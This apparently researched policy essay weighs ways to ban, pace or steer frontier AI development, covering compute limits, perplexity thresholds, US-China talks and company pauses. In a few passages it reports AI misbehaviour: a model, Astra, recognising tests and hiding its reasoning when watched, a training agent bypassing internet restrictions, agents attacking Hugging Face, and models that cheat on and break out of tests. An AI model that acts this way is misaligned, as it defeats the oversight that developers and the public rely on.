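Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 11.7 days on 1,000 chips and two years on 16. They assume less precise arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast, and somewhat better use of each chip. On their figures, someone could break the limit using only 16 legal, unmonitored chips, though they regard this as impractical.

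The larger problem is detecting sites with between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites down to about 10,000 H100s, and that detection becomes much harder below that. They rely on a single analysis of satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

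So satellites could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ by themselves. A site too small for them to identify could exceed it every month. The chips for one such site would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which most governments and many companies could afford. The roughly one million chips that are unaccounted for would be enough for a thousand of these sites. People would have to do most of the work of finding the sites, by reading sales records, questioning technicians and listening to informants.

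However, exceeding 10²⁴ operations is far short of building superintelligence. If dangerous abilities began at 10²⁷ operations, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need 79 years to reach that total. A site with 100,000 chips could reach it in nine and a half months, but it would be hard to hide. A strict limit leaves a wide margin between the smallest violation and a catastrophe, so inspectors can miss some violations without disaster.

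A cheat might also link several small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have used computers spread across continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), though these are much smaller than the leading models. The paper also relays an objection from Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over the world's computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he accepts that a skilled adversary might evade these measures. Mueller's objection is too strong while frontier training still takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, but it would become convincing if ordinary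 computers were enough.

### How long a fixed limit would last

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, a limit on training computation set m times below the dangerous level stays below that level for ln m / ln r years. Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Tenfold margin lasts | Thousandfold margin lasts |
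|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 20 months |

If training a dangerous model took at least 10²⁷ operations today and that minimum fell 3-fold a year, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could train one in a month by early 2033. Progress might be less steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the slowest rate in the table.

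Governments could respond by lowering the limit each year, but they would also have to reduce the number of chips people could own without monitoring. If that number fell by a factor of three each year, it would shrink from 16 to one in two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to start checking ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

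### Restricting research

The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research that makes training cheaper, including better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to train on scattered computers, and more efficient chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

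Each government would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and American and Chinese officials would interview some of them and check where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and say that a few hundred of these are commonly thought to be critical. That is few enough for a government to notice if many of them disappeared into a secret laboratory. A government would find it harder to know what researchers were thinking about at home, and a completely different approach might need only a small team and ordinary computers.

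One objection is that a treaty may prohibit the research needed to end it safely. A technique that helps a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, so banning everything that improves models might also stop work on alignment. The draft treaty allows exceptions for safety testing, but officials would have to judge an idea before anyone knew what it could do.

Restrictions on ideas also have a mixed record. The United States treated cryptography as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, but strong encryption is now standard in smartphones. American law also makes some nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide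 whether the rule violated freedom of speech. A law against publishing algorithms would probably face a similar challenge.

The research restrictions would also become far less effective if AI could do the research itself, because officials could interview every human expert and still miss the work. METR's estimates of faster progress at Anthropic suggest that this problem is no longer remote. Even so, a lasting ban seems hard to achieve without limits on research. Officials would otherwise have to monitor smaller and smaller computers until the ban failed or covered the ones in people's homes.

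### What arms control suggests

Supporters of a ban often point to treaties on other dangerous technologies. Those treaties have worked best where outsiders could see violations and countries had little to gain from cheating.

| Technology | What others could see | Who gained by cheating | How well the ban held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Reactors, enrichment plants and explosions | States that wanted to deter an attack | Nine countries have them, far fewer than many feared |
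| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles and factories, though many chemicals have civilian uses | Mainly governments fighting people without protection | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles; Syria kept using some |
| Biological weapons | Very little, because weapons work resembles medical research | States that wanted a secret weapon | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| AI above a training limit | Large data centres, but not small clusters or algorithms | Anyone who could control the result | No such ban exists |

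The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Far fewer did, so the treaty appears to have helped, though American and Soviet protection also gave many countries less reason to build their own. It did not stop everyone. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, while North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq was a member and was regularly inspected, but inspectors discovered the extent of its secret programme only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. They had mostly visited the sites that Iraq declared, and an AI treaty could easily repeat that mistake.

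Nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, as Miotti notes, but this is little evidence that inspections work. The countries with the most weapons never gave them up, and they refrained from using them largely for fear of retaliation. A ban on superintelligence would require its strongest members to give up something they were actively trying to build.

Chemical weapons were easier to abandon because they are of little use against soldiers with masks and protective suits. Members of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production sites, and by 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under inspection. The convention protected civilians less well. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons against its own people, who could not retaliate in kind.

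The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its size mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. His case supports the MIRI draft's emphasis on informants but also shows how long they can take to come forward.

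Enforcing an AI ban would at first be more like nuclear arms control, since frontier training needs large buildings, rare equipment and a lot of electricity. Better algorithms would gradually make it more like biological arms control, because small teams could do prohibited work that outsiders couldn't distinguish from legal work. If governments are going to have a ban at all, this is a good argument for starting early, and a reason not to expect the same rules to work for decades.

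The incentive to cheat would depend on what governments believed. If they all thought that superintelligence would escape anyone's control, they would see cheating as suicidal. But President Trump thinks whoever wins superintelligence wins, and a government that shares his view has more to gain from breaking an AI treaty than from breaking almost any other. Even frightened governments could change their minds if a laboratory claimed to have solved alignment. Scher and colleagues write that earlier treaties show that similar rules are politically possible, but not that a ban on superintelligence would work.

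### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argue that no major power could safely let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. A threatened government would therefore sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Since every major power would expect this, none would try to build it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

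Enforcing a ban by threatening to disable a rival's computers is attractive because it requires very little trust. A government that can carry out the threat does not have to believe its rival's promises. The threat also discourages secrecy, because a government that fears attack has a reason to show that its data centres are used for harmless work.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to attack. A nuclear explosion is easy to detect, but an ambitious training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside. Under the earlier assumptions, a million chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days. A rival that noticed halfway through would have about two weeks to find out what the run was for and decide whether to risk a war. If the breakthrough came from a better algorithm, rivals might see nothing unusual.

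Sabotage also tends to delay a project more than end it. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An AI project might recover faster, because its engineers could keep copies of the model elsewhere. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons would be much more dangerous, and its government might even start a war because it mistook ordinary spying for preparations to attack.

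*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, includes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime among the possible futures and lists research questions about how likely it is and how governments could make it more stable. A treaty can help stabilize it by defining violations and giving each side a way to prove it hasn't committed any. The MIRI draft combines a treaty with sabotage, which it relies on if inspections and sanctions fail. Sabotage seems useful as a last resort but a poor substitute for an agreement, especially between two countries that could destroy each other by mistake.

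### The United States and China after Shenzhen

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have begun to talk, though not about a ban. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

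Xi and Trump's meeting on 19 November produced no limits on AI development. The Chinese government's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

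Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that begins with joint declarations and shared information. The governments would then disclose where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Incident warnings and shared testing practice belong near the start. They would be useful even without a ban and could help officials on both sides get to know one another. But neither government has announced that it will let the other count its chips.

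The US-China dispute over chips could make a ban harder to enforce. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Such rules may slow Chinese developers and force American companies to find out who is using their chips, which inspectors would also need to know. But they also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and advanced chips will be harder to count if more countries can make them.

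The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. A disagreement over exports could therefore disrupt talks on AI safety before they reach inspections. Xi currently appears more willing than Trump to endorse coordination, but this commits him to little because nobody is asking to inspect Chinese data centres.

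### Would enforcement create dangerous powers?

Governments could use the powers needed to enforce a ban against their own people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse centralised data centres, monitoring and the tracking of researchers. They argue that having no ban would be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with few ways for anyone else to stop them.

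This comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey its owners. Someone who expects it to take 50 years would be accepting definite new police powers to prevent a distant danger. The reply also leaves out other policies. For example, a government could supervise AI companies closely without following researchers from job to job.

The powers in the draft also differ in how much they threaten ordinary people. A register of large chip clusters is fairly harmless, since few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of chips. The United States already stations inspectors permanently in nuclear power plants and does not let slaughterhouses operate without them, and this has not made it a police state. Monitoring researchers is more dangerous, because a government could use the interviews and employment records to intimidate a critic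 who studies machine learning. If the chip allowance shrank to a single machine, inspectors would have a reason to enter private homes.

The treaty could itself subordinate people in other countries. Under the draft, the United States and China could change the rules for every member without anyone else's vote. Other governments could propose amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. A country that left would have to surrender its chips and might face attack if it resumed prohibited work. People in Kenya or Brazil would then live under decisions they could not refuse or effectively contest, made by people they could not replace. Two governments could probably act faster than 190, but they would be protecting people from subordination to AI partly by subordinating them to the United States and China. A larger council, majority votes and an independent court would reduce this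 problem, but they would also slow decisions and make those two countries less likely to join.

Existing AI systems would also remain in use under a ban, and some could already help a government monitor its citizens. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and rely more on automatic checks there. But these are the sites where a head of government could install AI systems loyal only to him, as in the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe. Full inspection of military data centres could reduce the danger, but Barnett warns that governments may be unwilling to allow it.

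## What would it take to steer the pace and safety of development?

Steering avoids some of the problems of a ban, because a government that lets companies train large models does not have to hunt for every hidden chip or interview researchers. But the government still needs a way to make a company wait when its models become more capable than its safeguards can handle. Most of the proposals from autumn 2026 would use capability thresholds for this.

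### How a threshold works

A complete threshold rule has five parts: a measure of what models can do, a level on that measure, a description of the evidence a developer needs to go past that level, someone to check the evidence, and a consequence for failing.

Suppose a government wants to restrict models that can hack. It could measure how many of 100 practice attacks a model completes on its own, and set a threshold of 30. A developer whose model scored higher would have to show that the public version refused to attack anyone. An independent laboratory would try 3,000 times to bypass the refusals, and the developer could not release the model if any attempt succeeded.

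Vague wording can make a testing rule useless. If a model's refusals fail once in every 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. A rule that only requires "thorough testing" might let the testers stop after 300, which would leave a 74% chance that they find nothing and the developer passes without lying.

AI companies already have loose rules of this kind, called if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model gains a certain ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, concedes that these commitments are often vague and poorly justified. He defends them as first drafts that companies can try out and improve, which might be years faster than waiting for mature research. This defence was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that agents have broken into real companies.

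### What the proposals of autumn 2026 leave blank

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support for some of this, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

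On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI adopted the idea in its statement of 30 November and added that the test for crossing the first limit should be whether people can monitor the model. Neither text gives a number for the limit. Sam Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

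The same day, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would slow the use of new models to build their successors. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's safety did not match its abilities.

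Anthropic had already given a few congressional offices a narrower draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government stop a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

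| Proposal | Measure | Level | Evidence needed to pass | Who checks | If a developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Blank | Blank | Blank | Evaluators inside each company | They report it; no penalty named |
| Pachocki, 22 November | Perplexity and other measurements | Blank | A milestone in monitoring, still to be defined | Blank | Blank |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Perplexity and other evaluations | Blank | Proof that people can monitor the model | Blank | Blank |
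| Amodei, 30 November | Capability, with no test named | Blank | Matching safety standards, still to be written | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | Authorities can block training or use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Expected harm | $1 billion, or 50 people | Safety tests and outside reviews | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department can ask a federal judge to halt the model |

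OpenAI proposes a measure but no authority to enforce it. A legislature could give that job to the authority Amodei proposes, which lacks a measure of its own. OpenAI was more specific about institutions three years earlier. In *governance of superintelligence*, its leaders suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI's abilities and an international inspector modelled on the IAEA.

The level is the hardest part to set, because nobody knows how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Anthropic's draft bill gives figures, but they describe harm that has not yet happened. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents companies have disclosed came near $1 billion in damage or caused widespread deaths, so officials would have to persuade a judge with a forecast. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that an independent evaluator's assessment would support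 the request. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a critical commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Cimino also said that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into law.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the five principles but doubts that they have "teeth". He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, since a company could fill one with reassuring prose. He also reports that companies have not shown outside evaluators everything employees can see, because they want to protect their trade secrets. This is a serious gap because evaluators need to examine a new training method to tell whether it makes a model harder to monitor.

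Anthropic's draft bill would also give no one grounds to stop a model that replaced a country's workers and officials without escaping or helping with a weapon.

### How perplexity works

Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that did come next.

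Suppose a test passage has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. Their product is 0.04, or 1 in 25. The fourth root of 25 is 2.24, which is the model's perplexity. On average, the model did as well as someone guessing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which here is 0.80. If a better model gave the second token 40% instead of 25%, its perplexity would be 1.99 and its log-perplexity 0.69.

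That is roughly the distance between today's leading models and the range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities".

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
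| Where Pachocki expects the next big change | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

The log-perplexities are OpenAI's, and the other columns follow from them if the company uses natural logarithms. Pachocki prefers this measure to ordinary tests because those go out of date. Researchers could learn almost nothing about GPT-4 from a test that was hard for GPT-3, but perplexity can still distinguish models built years apart. It also has an advantage over training compute, because when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with less compute, the model can fall under a compute limit while its perplexity stays the same.

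However, a better perplexity score shows only that a model has improved, not what it can now do. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 might therefore take effect too late, or it might hold back harmless models.

### What perplexity misses

Models often get much better answers when they work through a problem in writing before they reply. Developers train them to do this mostly after pretraining, the main stage of training, and it does not improve the perplexity score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. An industry limit adopted in 2023 and set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

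Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare, because the laboratories divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, the four probabilities have a combined logarithm of −3.22, so the average is 0.80. If another company's software split the same passage into five tokens and its model predicted the whole passage equally well, the score would be 0.64. That model would appear to have gone past Pachocki's danger range, though it was no better than the first. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead, which every company would count the same way.

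The choice of text matters too. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, which competitors can't normally see. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same code, but Microsoft could run the test only because OpenAI gave permission and both companies use the same tokens. A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on, and somebody would have to keep it secret.

Google DeepMind researchers raise a different doubt in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. They say a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model can score well by predicting a common mistake.

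Some text is impossible to predict, so perplexity also has a floor, and no one knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 15%. Limits that looked evenly spaced might therefore permit much larger jumps in ability towards the end.

OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, but perplexity is a poor measure for this. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people predict text worse than even small models do, so human scores are not a useful baseline. Perplexity seems good enough for companies and governments to use in flagging models for closer inspection, which is partly how Pachocki intends it, but not as the sole basis for deciding what they may build.

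### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's most concrete rule would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The regulator could extend the wait. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

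The rule would have little effect while people do most of the research and new models take many months. It would matter most if AI made each generation much faster to build. If each model could produce a better successor in ten days, a company could go through 36 generations in a year without a wait. A 90-day wait before each generation would reduce that to three, and a 60-day wait to five. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would still allow 15.

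A wait limits how often a company can move to a more capable model, but not how much more capable that model is. Companies could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of models that each fell just short of "significantly more capable", unless the law counted their combined improvement. During the wait, they could continue research with the previous model. Even so, human researchers would get two or three months to examine each new system before it influenced the design of another, and a breach would probably leave records that evaluators inside the company could find.

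Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for slowing only the release of models. It compares models to drugs, which companies can experiment with freely in the laboratory but must prove safe before pharmacies sell them. The comparison fails because an untested drug cannot leave the laboratory by itself, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model. A rule on release would also leave companies free to use AI to build better AI in private.

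### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to specifying all five parts. Its measure is training compute and its level is 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission checks compliance. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

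But crossing the European threshold only triggers duties, and the Act does not specify how low the risk must be before a company may continue. It also applies mainly to models that companies offer on the European market. It would largely not cover a laboratory in San Francisco that used a new model only for its own research.

American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety plans, and all covered developers must report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who reveal dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists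 Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency bills Anthropic has backed.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum European penalty would be $1.5 billion, while California's would be $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of its revenue. SB 53 also gives no official the power to hold back a dangerous model. It mainly affects what the public and employees can find out, and even this has limits. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while continuing to use another for its real decisions.

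Compute thresholds can go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a model's abilities depend increasingly on the software around it and on the computing power used to run it. They propose regulating large developers themselves, as American law does with banks and insurers, so that new products would not need new definitions. Anthropic's proposed framework of June 2026 combines both approaches. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

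Such a test would exempt small firms, which partly answers critics' worry, reported by Asianet Newsable, that regulation would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards. But established companies could still shape the tests that a growing competitor would later have to pass, and a small firm with a very efficient method could build something dangerous before the law applied to it.

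Congress might also weaken the state laws. Baker Botts says Anthropic's draft bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, Cimino said the company would revise the draft to make the states' role clearer. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every rule.

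The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is not binding. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor can tell the public that a company has broken its commitments, but can't force the company to keep them. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom.

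### How companies have restrained themselves

AI companies have weakened their written promises as competition has increased. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

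Anthropic's pledge to pause applies only if it has a significant lead. In a close race, when such a pledge is most necessary, no company has that lead, so none would have to pause even if every developer adopted the same condition.

Later in 2026, companies acted somewhat better than they had promised to. In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run while it improved security and tested Astra, its new model. The testers found that Astra recognized about half of the tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, they told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause allowed time for tests, but there was no rule for what should happen if they were inconclusive.

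OpenAI paused again in September, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent in training had got round limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company says the pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors and that it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. That uncertainty is a good argument for shared rules, since a company would lose much less by waiting if it knew its competitors had stopped too.

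Anthropic decided to delay its next model by at least six weeks. According to Amodei, the decision did not follow an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security faults in its internal systems. It has also put its most sensitive models on restricted computers to make them harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

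A six-week delay is substantial for the leading American companies, which Amodei says are often only a few months apart. It could use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Fear of China therefore seems a poor reason to rule out delays of this length, though it becomes a better one if they accumulate. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This might give American companies more time, but Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that it has also convinced Chinese state media that the call for a slowdown is a plan to hold China back.

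Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, Gupta reports, although the company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks. It had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors in its listing filing that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

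Companies have therefore shown that they can survive a pause of a few weeks. But they chose when each pause began and ended, and none has held back a finished line of research long enough to lose its competitive position.

### Would slower progress only delay the same outcome?

Some critics call pacing "nowhere near enough" and want to stop the technology entirely. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one in 2032 is no safer than building it in 2029. Amodei says he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain what this belief rests on or how he would discover that it was wrong.

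Amodei replies that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Models then, he says, were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to prevent such failures would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do cheat and break out of tests, which gives researchers real failures to study. He thinks even another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

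Whether he is right depends on how long the safety work takes and whether it slows down too. Suppose that, at today's speed, companies are two years from building AI they could not control, and researchers need three years to learn how to control it. Halving the speed of development would give them four years, which is enough. But if they needed 20 years, development would have to slow tenfold, which is close to a ban. Halving the speed would also fail if researchers could learn only from newer models, because their three years of work would then take six.

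The best reason to expect some benefit from delay is that researchers have not finished studying existing models. Pachocki thinks the need is urgent because AI could produce an avalanche of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. But the steps companies have taken so far are small compared with what Amodei asks for. Every leading company would have to make about nine delays like Anthropic's to gain a year.

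Amodei says that extra time would also allow more public deliberation about how society uses AI. The extra time would help prevent subordination only if legislators used it to decide who will own the machines and which decisions people will keep making, because a company could meet every safety threshold without settling either question.

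## What would it take to keep work, wealth and decisions in human hands?

Suppose an electricity company replaces all its engineers with AI systems that always obey, never deceive anyone and rarely make mistakes. The systems could pass every safety test proposed in autumn 2026, but the engineers could no longer threaten to cut off the power. If most employers did the same, people could become unnecessary even if the AI systems caused no accidents. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to steer what companies build AI to do, who owns it and what it may decide, as well as how safe it is.

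### Building AI that needs workers

Companies tend to develop whatever technology earns their owners the most, even if another would do more good overall. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) examine how a government might change that choice. They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare but cannot move money from rich to poor, so she can help workers only by choosing technologies that make their labour more valuable.

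| Technology | Total output | Workers' pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces workers | 110 | 50 | 60 |
| Assists workers | 106 | 60 | 46 |

Without intervention, owners will replace the workers because they earn 14 more by doing so. A planner who could move money freely would also choose replacement, since the larger total would be enough to compensate everyone. But if she can't move money freely, and thinks a dollar is worth twice as much to a worker as to an owner, she would prefer assistance, which scores 166 (twice 60, plus 46), to replacement, which scores 160 (twice 50, plus 60). She could get the owners to choose assistance by taxing replacement by more than 14. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the right tax depends on how much a technology changes each group's earnings and how much that group needs the money.

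They also find that when workers have bargaining power, firms choose technologies that make workers easier to replace, even if those technologies are less efficient. Some automation would therefore happen only because it weakens workers, and a government could discourage this kind of automation without making the country poorer.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, set a stricter standard for helping workers. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable, and of their five kinds of technological change, only the creation of new tasks for people does so unambiguously. Two of their three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics show the difference. One gives such exact instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could maintain a plane. Another analyzes a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, then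 suggests which tests to run. Both still need a person to do the work, but an airline with the first tool could replace a striking mechanic with almost anyone.

By this standard, some technologies that create jobs have drawbacks as well as benefits. Korinek and Stiglitz praise navigation systems because they let people who don't know a city work there as drivers. The same systems make experienced taxi drivers easier to replace, because their knowledge of the streets becomes less valuable.

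In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects that he still does not know what the term means after reading the paper. His complaint is partly fair, because a tool's effect often depends on how an employer uses it. An airline could give its trained mechanics the tool that suggests tests, or use the tool as a reason to train fewer mechanics. A tax inspector could not tell which from the software. This makes it hard to tax or subsidise individual products, and is a reason to prefer broader measures.

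### Taxes, subsidies and public research

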